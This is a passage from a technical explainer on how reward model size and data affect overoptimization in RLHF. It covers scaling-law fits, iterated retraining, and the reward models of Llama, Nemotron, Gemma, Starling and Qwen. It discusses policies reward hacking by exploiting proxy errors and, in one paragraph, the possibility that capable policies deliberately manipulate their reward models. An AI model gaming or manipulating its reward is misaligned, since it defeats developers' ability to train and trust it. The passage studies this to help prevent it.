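| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.15 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 1.67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

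For best-of-n, the smaller β moves the peak from about 1,400 samples per prompt to about 180,000 and raises the best attainable gold reward by a third. For reinforcement learning, the same reduction in β multiplies the KL distance at the peak by more than five, because β appears in the exponent of the formula for that distance. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before gold reward starts to fall.

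How far past the peak a developer can go also depends on the method. In the first row, the gold reward would return to its starting level at d = 5, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to get there. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL distance of about 10 before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach that distance.

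Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n equation at this same distance. They chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, a KL distance of about 6, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The equation predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose its form.

The reinforcement learning equation is known to be wrong at the start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version predicted later training much worse. The equation fits the range tested, but nobody had derived it from theory.

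The equation seems to describe more than one training method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted it to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The equation had half the error of a quadratic in KL distance, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fit about as well as the equation did. Their data support a hump-shaped curve in d more than they support the logarithm.

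### What a larger reward model changes

To isolate the effect of reward model size, Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy, and only β changed. With both methods, β fell as the proxy grew.

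The reinforcement learning result is simpler to use because, if α is constant, the position and height of the peak depend only on β, which depends on the reward model's size. A developer who had measured a few small reward models could estimate how far they could train a policy against a larger one before reaching the peak, if the trend continued.

The proxy scores keep growing roughly linearly with d, and Gao and colleagues could not find an equation that fitted them well. They explain the gap between the proxy and gold curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. Part of the gap is regressional Goodhart, which comes from random noise in the proxy. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent random error, and the error has a third of the true reward's variance, then 75% of any gain in proxy score is real. This kind of error makes the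 gold reward rise more slowly but can't make it fall.

The gold reward falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about responses unlike its training data, which the classification calls extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to this, and take its decline with reward model size to mean that larger reward models are more robust.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A single pass over four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons did not improve it. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

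Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gave one in 2026, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three sizes of proxy from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward a proxy could produce grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This held at all three proxy sizes, over a range from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The 2026 experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, so they don't show whether the law holds when the policy is trained.

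#### How the gold model's size affects the result

Researchers who use this design usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and that a large gold model's preferences are similarly hard for smaller proxies to capture. In the 2022 experiment, the largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model.

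In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues added a warning that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. The 3-billion-parameter proxy may share many of the gold model's mistakes, which can't be detected from the gold scores. Some of the apparent benefit of size could therefore come from larger proxies' resemblance to the gold model. This resemblance is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because β was already falling among proxies hundreds of times smaller than the gold model.

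### Two policy sizes

The same paper contains the first direct test of whether a larger policy exploits a reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with the 3-billion-parameter one. The four pairings cover a wide range of size ratios:

| Reward model | Ratio with the 1.2-billion policy | Ratio with the 6-billion policy |
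|---|---|---|
| 12 million parameters | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 3 billion parameters | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The results were similar with both proxies.

In Anthropic's experiments, no policy had been larger than its reward model. In this study, the 6-billion-parameter policy was 500 times the size of the smaller proxy reward model, yet it did not overoptimize more than the smaller policy did. Increasing the ratio by shrinking the reward model, however, made the gold reward score peak after much less optimization. Within this range, the reward model's absolute size predicts overoptimization, and the ratio adds little to the prediction.

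The larger policy also covered a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps. Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward model supplies the evidence. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the response's reward. On this view, a larger policy models the human demonstrations better, so it starts from a better prior, but the reward model reweights its responses in the same way. This would explain the similar peaks if the reward model's errors are about equally common in both policies' responses, which nobody measured.

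Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart. That is weak evidence for a general rule, and they say that a more careful study might find trends they missed. A 2025 study of repeated retraining nevertheless cited the finding as a reason to use a single policy size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes it as weak dependence across two sizes.

Later results are mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In their methods the policy also acts as its own reward model, so the benefit could come from the larger policy or the larger reward model. But in one set of runs by Raychev and colleagues, larger policies peaked after fewer training steps.

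### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The reinforcement learning equation also gives an estimate of what a developer gains by collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during training, as Anthropic did every week. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then covers a distance d/k and earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

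R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Covering the same distance d in k rounds instead of one raises the gold reward by β d log k. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 1.79. Splitting that distance into two rounds would raise the reward to 3.04, and five rounds would raise it to 4.68. The peak would also move to k times the original distance, because each round could run to its own peak.

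These gains can't continue indefinitely, since the formula would allow arbitrarily high rewards with enough rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short. It also assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The second assumption has some support, because KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

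Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Retraining reduced overoptimization. After one round, policies that moved beyond a KL distance of about 200 had negative gold scores, while in the fourth round the gold scores stayed positive even at large distances. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

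Neither assumption fits their best method well. It trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the supervised model each round. The reward models improved from round to round, so the coefficients were probably changing, and because the policy restarted, the distances from separate rounds did not add together. Policies that continued from the previous round, the case the formula describes, did worse. Once they had overoptimized, further rounds with better reward models often failed to fix them. The direction of the estimate is right, but β d log k does not reliably predict the size of the gain.

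### InstructGPT on the map

InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and trained against the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had chosen for its cost and stability.

| | Range in the 2022 experiments | InstructGPT's largest pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 3 million to 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Policy | 1.2 billion and 6 billion | 175 billion |
| Size ratio | 0.002 to 2.5 | 0.034 |

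InstructGPT's ratio of reward model size to policy size is well inside the tested range, but both models are larger than any tested. The reward model is only one doubling beyond the largest proxy, on a trend that covers ten doublings. The policy is 29 times as large as the bigger of the two policies tested. Anyone who uses the paper to defend InstructGPT's small reward model has to assume that policy size continues not to matter all the way up to that size.

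The experiments also give no way to judge the 6-billion-parameter reward model itself, because its scores defined the truth. If it had also served as the proxy, the proxy and gold curves would have been identical and overoptimization would have been impossible. But the gold model did make errors. In the sponge riddle, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness in the road. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than it scored the sponge. InstructGPT's policies were trained on scores like these, and only human ratings could have shown how much the policies gained by exploiting errors in them.

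InstructGPT was trained with a KL penalty, which most of Gao and colleagues' runs lacked. When they added one, it had the same effect as stopping early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but its gold reward at any given distance from that point was no better. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds for InstructGPT, the penalty may have stopped the policy before its gold reward peaked, but it did not make the reward model harder to exploit.

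The equations may also not hold for more capable policies, which might deliberately manipulate their reward models. The Goodhart classification calls this the adversarial case. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture it, because their models were too weak to carry out such a strategy. They thought later systems could plausibly do so, perhaps with an abrupt break from the earlier trends, and advised caution in extrapolating their results.

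## 2023: Llama 2 builds its reward models from chat checkpoints

OpenAI's scaling law compared reward models by parameter count. In July 2023, Meta gave a different reason for choosing a reward model, that it should have the same knowledge as the policy. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of language models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and chat versions that Meta trained with RLHF.

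Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because the two goals can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is helpful but unsafe. Using separate models avoided most of this conflict. Anthropic had trained single reward models on both goals and found that the larger ones handled the conflict better.

Meta built each reward model by replacing the last layer of a chat model checkpoint with the usual scalar head, which outputs a single number. It then trained the model for one pass over the comparisons, because longer training had led to overfitting. The paper does not specify whether the checkpoint came from supervised fine-tuning or from a later round of RLHF.

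Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and rated how much better their choice was. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, totaling 1,418,091 across all batches, about ten times Anthropic's fixed set. Meta also added public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Before each new round of policy training, it collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses, as Anthropic had done.

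### The information mismatch argument

The case for starting from a chat checkpoint takes only a few sentences in the paper. Written out in full, with an unstated second premise, it runs as follows:

1. The policy learned many facts in pretraining, and its answers draw on them.
2. A reward model can penalize an invented fact only if it has the knowledge to recognize the invention.
3. If the two models have different knowledge (an "information mismatch"), the reward model may therefore favor hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.
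4. A reward model that starts as a copy of the chat model has the same knowledge, so the mismatch does not arise.

Meta initializes its reward models from chat checkpoints to give them the chat models' knowledge. Each reward model therefore has as many parameters as the checkpoint it was copied from.

Within one model family, however, knowledge depends heavily on size. All four Llama 2 models trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, yet their average score on two tests of factual knowledge rose from 48.9% at 7 billion parameters to 63.6% at 70 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model would lack many facts that a 70-billion-parameter policy can state. The argument counts against pairing a small reward model with a large policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It gives no clear reason to avoid a reward model larger than the policy, because the larger model would probably have most of the policy's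 knowledge and more.

Meta's premises would also allow a reward model to start from the raw pretrained model. That model already has the facts, which come from pretraining, and Meta's supervised fine-tuning added only 27,540 examples of its own. OpenAI had found that different starting points gave similar results for InstructGPT's reward model, but Meta published no such comparison.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a reward model that starts with the right knowledge may not use it. It learns from labelers' choices, and Anthropic's reward models scored a fluent, false account of presidential elections higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Further training may also damage the knowledge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its next generation of models, has some evidence of this. Meta built a reward model for answers about images partly from its text reward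 model, and freezing the text part during training generally improved accuracy, especially on tasks that required the reward model to judge from its knowledge.

### Which reward model scored which policy

Touvron and colleagues do not say which reward model they paired with each policy, but they give three clues. The reward models had the same architecture as the language models. The highest learning rate in reward model training was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the others, so Meta evidently trained reward models of several sizes. Meta also scored the policy's samples with the best reward model available at the time. Larger reward models were generally more accurate, so the best one probably had 70 billion parameters, which would make it the same size as the largest policy.

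Meta used those scores for rejection sampling, which is best-of-n sampling followed by fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring answers. The first four RLHF versions used only this method.

Only the 70-billion-parameter policy generated samples. Meta trained the smaller policies on answers selected from those samples, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size matters little for them at this stage. This training does not search for responses that the reward model overrates, but a 7-billion-parameter policy can still learn errors that the reward model missed in the larger policy's answers. Meta left the effects of this distillation for future work.

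OpenAI's objections to a large reward model also apply less to rejection sampling. The method doesn't use a value model, which an unstable reward model would initialize poorly. Sampling and scoring can run one after the other, so the policy and the reward model don't have to be in memory at the same time.

After the fourth version, Meta added PPO, and the paper gives PPO settings for all four policy sizes. The ratio of reward model size to policy size was 1 in every case if each policy trained against reward models built from its own checkpoint, but 10 for the smallest policy if the 70-billion-parameter reward models scored every policy. The information mismatch argument is compatible with either arrangement.

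PPO used the safety reward model's score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness reward model's score otherwise. With reward and value models as large as the policy, training the largest policy would have involved five networks totaling 350 billion parameters, slightly fewer than for InstructGPT's largest policy. Each PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses, so each policy trained on about 100,000 to 205,000 responses, fewer than InstructGPT's 256,000.

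### Accuracy by strength of preference

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set and reported accuracy separately for each rating. The paper does not give the size of the reward models that produced these figures.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
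| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model scored 63.2% overall on Meta's comparisons, below the 72.4% for InstructGPT's reward model. Meta's pairs seem to have been harder, since the same model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries. Its average on Meta's pairs would have been 66.0% if all four ratings had been equally common, which means that close calls outnumbered clear ones. The share of close calls also grew as the policy improved, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

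The safety model's average depends even more on the mix of pairs. The model was right on 94.3% of pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe, but these made up only 18% of the safety data. It was right on 56.9% of pairs in which both responses were safe and 59.9% of pairs in which both were unsafe. Weighting these three figures by their shares of the data gives 64.7%, almost exactly the published average.

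Meta added a term to the safety reward model's loss to train the model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Average accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that the model identified rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

Meta also asked GPT-4 to choose the better response in each pair. GPT-4 matched annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs, 4.6 points below Meta's reward model. Yet GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.9% for Llama 2. Training on comparisons made under the same guidelines apparently helped more on these pairs than extra knowledge did. The information mismatch argument could still hold, since invented facts may have decided only a few of the pairs.

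#### The margin loss

To make use of the ratings, Meta added a margin m to the usual pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In one version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the rest. With a margin of 3, the loss falls to 0.69 only when the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, whereas the ordinary loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. The reward model therefore learns to give clearly different responses scores that are further apart.

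These margins raised the helpfulness model's overall accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy on the clearest pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on the closest pairs fell slightly. Margins a third as large gave 63.0% overall and improved accuracy in every category. The margins also pushed scores toward two extremes, and Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

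### More parameters, more data and better policies

Meta trained reward models of different sizes on the growing set of comparisons. Larger models were generally more accurate with the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when all the available data had been used. The size trend can't show whether the extra parameters helped directly or through the extra knowledge that larger Llama 2 models had.

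Touvron and colleagues wrote that, all else being equal, "an improvement of the reward model can be directly translated into an ..." in the chat model. They reasoned that a chat model's quality is hard to define, whereas the reward model's task, ranking two responses, is unambiguous. They thought accuracy on pairs of clearly different responses mattered most for the policy.

If more accurate reward models produce better policies, larger reward models should too, because they are more accurate. OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT suggests otherwise, since its small reward models led to equally strong policies. Meta's successive versions of Llama 2-Chat don't settle the question, because the policy, the prompts and the comparisons changed along with the reward model. A proper test would require training copies of the same policy against reward models that differ only in accuracy, as later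 experiments tried to do. Meta also checked its reward model's scores against those of a second, more general reward model and saw no divergence.

### Llama 3: a pretrained checkpoint and no margin

A year later, Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a chat one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't explain why, but the change fits the view that the useful knowledge comes from pretraining. The paper also doesn't state the reward model's size. It does say that its methods apply to the 405-billion-parameter model unless noted otherwise, and it notes no exception for the reward model, which implies that the reward model was also that size. If so, it would be 2.3 times the size of WebGPT's and would again give a ratio of 1.

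Meta dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the data grew. It also discarded every pair in which the annotator had rated the chosen response only slightly or marginally better. A similar filter on Llama 2's test pairs would have raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 63.2% to between 67.5% and 80.7% without any change to the model. The account of the Llama 3 reward model gives no accuracy figure. For some prompts, annotators also improved the better response by editing it, which gave the reward model three ranked responses.

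In each of six rounds, the latest policy typically wrote 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and the reward model picked the best for supervised fine-tuning. The policy then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* therefore describes the reward model as only a filter. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

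Choosing the best of 10 to 30 answers is mild optimization. It corresponds to a KL distance of about 1.4 to 2.4 per round, well short of the distances at which gold rewards usually fell in OpenAI's experiments. Llama 3 shows that Meta was willing to use a very large reward model, but not that a policy would have had trouble exploiting it under longer reinforcement learning.

The report also describes a limit on what a model can learn from its own output. In early coding experiments, training on data from a larger model greatly improved the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own data did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs and their unit tests and used the errors as feedback. Running a program can reveal a mistake that neither the policy nor a reward model with the same knowledge would detect.

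### What Meta has disclosed since

The clearest pairings come from two later papers about Meta's consumer products. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy using the "Love" reactions people leave on chatbot messages. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

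| System | Policy parameters | Grader parameters | Grader's starting point | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, largest policy | 70 billion | 70 billion (inferred) | Chat checkpoint | 1 (inferred) |
| Llama 3, largest policy | 405 billion | 405 billion (implied) | Pretrained checkpoint | 1 (implied) |
| User feedback, helpfulness | 70 billion | 70 billion | Llama 3 instruct | 1 |
| User feedback, safety and "Love" | 70 billion | 8 billion each | Llama 3 instruct | 0.11 |
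| CharacterFlywheel, preferences | 70 billion | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 | 1 |
| CharacterFlywheel, user behavior | 70 billion | Mostly 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 0.11 |

In both systems, Meta used a full-size reward model for the overall quality of a response and smaller ones for narrower signals. An 8-billion-parameter model was enough to predict whether a user would give a response a Love reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. Such a model needs little of the policy's factual knowledge, but Han and colleagues caution that it mainly captures a positive tone and should be used only with separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

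CharacterFlywheel also shows how much accuracy can vary at a fixed size. Meta retrained its 70-billion-parameter preference model as new comparisons arrived. The November 2024 version agreed with annotators on 61.9% of the pairs in the December batch, which it had not trained on. The next version, whose training data included that batch, agreed on 74.2%. This 12.3-point gain is about twice what Anthropic's formula gives for a 4,000-fold increase in parameters, though the two tasks differ.

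Nie and colleagues also used 405-billion-parameter models to generate candidate answers for rejection sampling. If the 70-billion-parameter preference model scored those answers too, as the description suggests, the ratio of reward model size to policy size was 0.17 for them.

Meta has disclosed much less about its main models since Llama 3. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses, then light DPO. The reinforcement learning stage made the choice of grader more important than it had been for Llama 3, but the announcement does not name a reward model or give its size or starting point. It does mention using Llama models as judges, but this was to remove easy examples from the fine-tuning data. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of public information, lists the same three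 stages.

Even the policy's size is unknown for Muse Spark, the model that followed in April 2026. *Life After Llama* lists its parameter count, architecture and training methods as undisclosed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) does describe reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and penalizes long thinking. That suggests verifiable rewards for at least some tasks, but Meta does not explain how it judged correctness or whether it used a learned grader.

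## 2024: reward models as large as the policy or larger

Readers have to infer the size of Meta's largest reward models from its reports, but in June 2024 NVIDIA released the weights of its reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. It has 340 billion parameters, as many as Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, the chat model that NVIDIA used it to help train. According to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA built the reward model on the pretrained base model rather than a chat checkpoint. Both models are dense, so the size ratio is 1 by either total or active parameters.

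### Five scores and one reward

This reward model learned to predict ratings, whereas most learn from choices between two responses. Annotators rated each response in a dataset called HelpSteer2 from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated every response, and quality checks removed about half of the ratings (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). This left 10,681 prompts with two responses each, less than 1% of the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2.

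NVIDIA replaced the base model's last layer with one that outputs five numbers, and trained the model to minimize the squared difference between those numbers and the annotators' ratings. A weighted sum turns the five into a single reward. The documentation for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* recommends these weights:

reward = 0.30 · helpfulness + 0.74 · correctness + 0.46 · coherence + 0.47 · complexity − 0.33 · verbosity

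Suppose one response gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. Its reward is 5.98. A second response gets 4 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for verbosity, and its reward is 4.88. The first response gets the higher reward because it is more accurate and less verbose, even though it was rated less helpful.

The weights came from a search for the best results on RewardBench, a public benchmark, so they aren't evidence of what NVIDIA values. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so shifting weight from one to the other changes few rankings.

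Wang and colleagues give two reasons for predicting ratings. First, a model that has to predict verbosity separately is less likely to confuse length with quality. Second, a 4 for helpfulness is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt, whereas the pairwise loss sets no common scale across prompts. A common scale matters to a developer who wants to discard everything below a fixed score.

### 70 billion parameters against 340 billion

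NVIDIA also trained a reward model from Llama 3 70B on the same data, again for two passes. The scores below are percent accuracies on RewardBench.

| Category | Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (a good response against a bad one) | 91.3 | 95.8 | +4.5 |
| Chat-Hard (a great response against a good one) | 80.3 | 87.1 | +6.8 |
| Safety | 92.8 | 91.5 | −1.3 |
| Reasoning | 90.7 | 93.7 | +3.0 |
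| Overall | 88.8 | 92.0 | +3.2 |

The larger model has 4.9 times as many parameters, or 2.3 doublings, so the overall gain is about 1.4 points per doubling. The gain was largest on Chat-Hard, the category most like the comparisons a reward model makes once its policy is good.

Besides differing in size, the two base models came from different companies and had different pretraining data, 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 9 trillion for Nemotron-4. NVIDIA also searched for learning rates and score weights separately for each. The 3.2 points therefore measure the effect of switching to a base model that was larger and also different in other ways. It is unknown how much of that gain a 340-billion-parameter Llama 3 would have shown.

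The choice of data mattered far more than model size. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base on three older datasets, and it scored 79.1% with Open Assistant, 73.9% with Anthropic's comparisons and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer. The lowest score is almost 23 points below what the same base reached with their newer dataset. Their comparison also includes ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained using data generated with GPT-4, which scored 90.8%. That is higher than their 70-billion-parameter model and only 1.2 points below the 340-billion one.

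### Filtering data is not the same as online reward

NVIDIA used its large reward model at four points in training the chat model:

1. It scored synthetic dialogues, and NVIDIA removed those below a threshold before supervised fine-tuning.
2. It ranked responses from several intermediate models to make preference pairs. Where a prompt had a checkable answer, NVIDIA used the check instead.
3. It picked out pairs whose preferred response was good in absolute terms, which gave 160,000 examples for DPO.
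4. It supplied the size of the gap between the two responses in each of 300,000 pairs, for a method that NVIDIA calls reward-aware preference optimization (RPO).

NVIDIA first ranked the responses by asking an ordinary language model to compare them. It switched to the reward model because the reward model was right on 87% of Chat-Hard pairs, compared with 54% for the language model.

RPO uses the reward model most directly. DPO treats the policy as having an implied reward for each response, β · log(π/π_ref), and pushes the implied reward of the chosen response as far as possible above that of the rejected one. It does this even when the rejected response was nearly as good, so the policy can unlearn good answers. RPO gives the policy a target. If a is the policy's implied gap and b is the gap between the reward model's scores, then

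loss = σ(b) · log( σ(b)/σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(b)) · log( (1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a)) )

The loss is zero when a equals b. With a gap of 1 point, the target probability for the chosen response is 73%, and training lowers the probability if it goes above that. On IFEval, a test with checkable instructions, three rounds of RPO raised the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction from 61.7% to 79.9%.

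In all four uses, the reward model scored responses that already existed. In online reinforcement learning, by contrast, each score changes what the policy writes next. If the reward model overrates some habit, the policy produces more of it and is rewarded again, so the error grows with every step. A filter with the same flaw lets some bad examples into a fixed dataset, where their share stays the same. Errors can still build up more slowly across rounds, because models trained on the filtered data wrote some of the next round's responses, but a developer can inspect the data between rounds.

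Filtering and PPO also differ in their hardware requirements. At two bytes per parameter, the reward model's weights take 680 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on a machine with eight H100 chips, so NVIDIA lists 16 as the requirement. Filtering is a one-time job, whereas PPO with four networks of this size would need to keep 1,360 billion parameters in memory throughout training. That is nearly twice the total OpenAI avoided by using a small reward model for InstructGPT. Nemotron-4 is therefore good evidence that a company found a 340-billion-parameter reward model worth building, but it provides almost no evidence about how well such a model performs in reinforcement learning.

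There is a little evidence of that kind at 70 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues used their Llama 3 70B reward model to train 70-billion-parameter policies in several ways, including these two:

- **Offline.** A policy that had already had one round of DPO on the human ratings wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy trained on those pairs with DPO.
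- **Online.** The supervised policy trained with PPO against the reward model's scores, for at most 64 steps of 128 responses. That is about 8,200 responses, 3% of InstructGPT's total.

The supervised policy scored 7.96 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades. Offline training raised this slightly to 8.09, and online training to 8.13. On TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true answers over common misconceptions, offline training raised the score from 60.3% to 63.3%, but online training lowered it to 56.3%. This drop came after a very short PPO run, even though the reward gave its largest weight to correctness and the reward model was as large as the policy.

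This may not be overoptimization. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy drifted because its training prompts had few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. Also, nearly all of the offline policy's gain came from the earlier round on human ratings, and the two methods used different prompts. But if drift is the explanation, a full-size reward model did not prevent it.

### Graders larger than their policies

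Google went above a ratio of 1. It used reinforcement learning to train its first open-weight Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, against a reward model of undisclosed size. *Gemma* (2024) also mentions a separate "high capacity model" that compared the policy's responses with those of baseline models. Google used these comparisons to choose training settings and to limit reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The policy did not train on the comparisons, so they could reveal a gain that existed only in the reward model's scores. Anthropic used reward models trained on the other half of its data for the same purpose, but a different and stronger judge should share fewer errors with the reward model used in training.

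A few months later, Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) described policies with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and a reward model "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". Google doesn't give the reward model's exact size or starting checkpoint, or specify which policy it means. Ten times the policies' unrounded sizes would be about 26, 92 and 272 billion parameters. If a single reward model served all three policies and was ten times the size of the largest, it was about 100 times the size of the smallest. Google says the new reward model was better suited to conversations with several turns, but doesn't explain why it needed to be so large.

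Nexusflow uploaded *Starling-LM-7B-beta* in March 2024. Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained this 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a 34-billion-parameter reward model, 4.9 times as large as the policy. The policy descends from Mistral 7B, while the reward model, *Starling-RM-34B*, started from Yi-34B-Chat, a chat model by another company. Meta's argument for giving the two models the same knowledge would count against this pairing, unless the larger model knew most of what the smaller one did.

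The team's previous reward model had 7 billion parameters. The new one raised average accuracy from 73.8% to 76.7% on three tests, covering human preference, truthfulness and safety. NVIDIA's comparison also involved a 4.9-fold increase in size and showed about the same gain. But the larger Starling model scored only 82.7% on RewardBench, well below the best 8-billion-parameter models of that spring.

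The reward model's size also did not remove the bias in its labels. GPT-4 had ranked the responses in the training data, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the reward model probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including one for longer answers. They separately note that the finished policy is sometimes verbose. This may be connected to the preference for longer answers, though nobody tested that.

For mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen team used one reward model for policies of every size. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives training settings for policies with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The reward model reportedly had 72 billion, making it about 10 times the size of the smaller policy and the same size as the larger. The team trained the policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's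 average, so it doesn't need the value model that PPO uses.

Qwen combined the reward model's score with a rule-based check of the final answer, so that a correct response always earned more than an incorrect one. One way to do this is to map the reward model's score to the range from 0 to 1 and subtract 1 if the answer is wrong. The score then affects only how correct responses rank against each other and how incorrect ones do. Errors in Qwen's large reward model could therefore do less harm than errors in Starling's, whose score was the whole reward apart from any KL penalty.

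### What a large grader costs

InstructGPT's reward model was small partly to save compute, but this reason is much weaker when the policy is small. By a common rule of thumb, a network performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about 6 for each token it trains on. The following estimate applies that rule to GRPO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, in billions of operations per token of response.

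| Step | 7-billion policy | 72-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the response | 14 | 144 |
| Reference model reads it | 14 | 144 |
| Reward model reads it | 144 | 144 |
| Policy trains on it | 42 | 432 |
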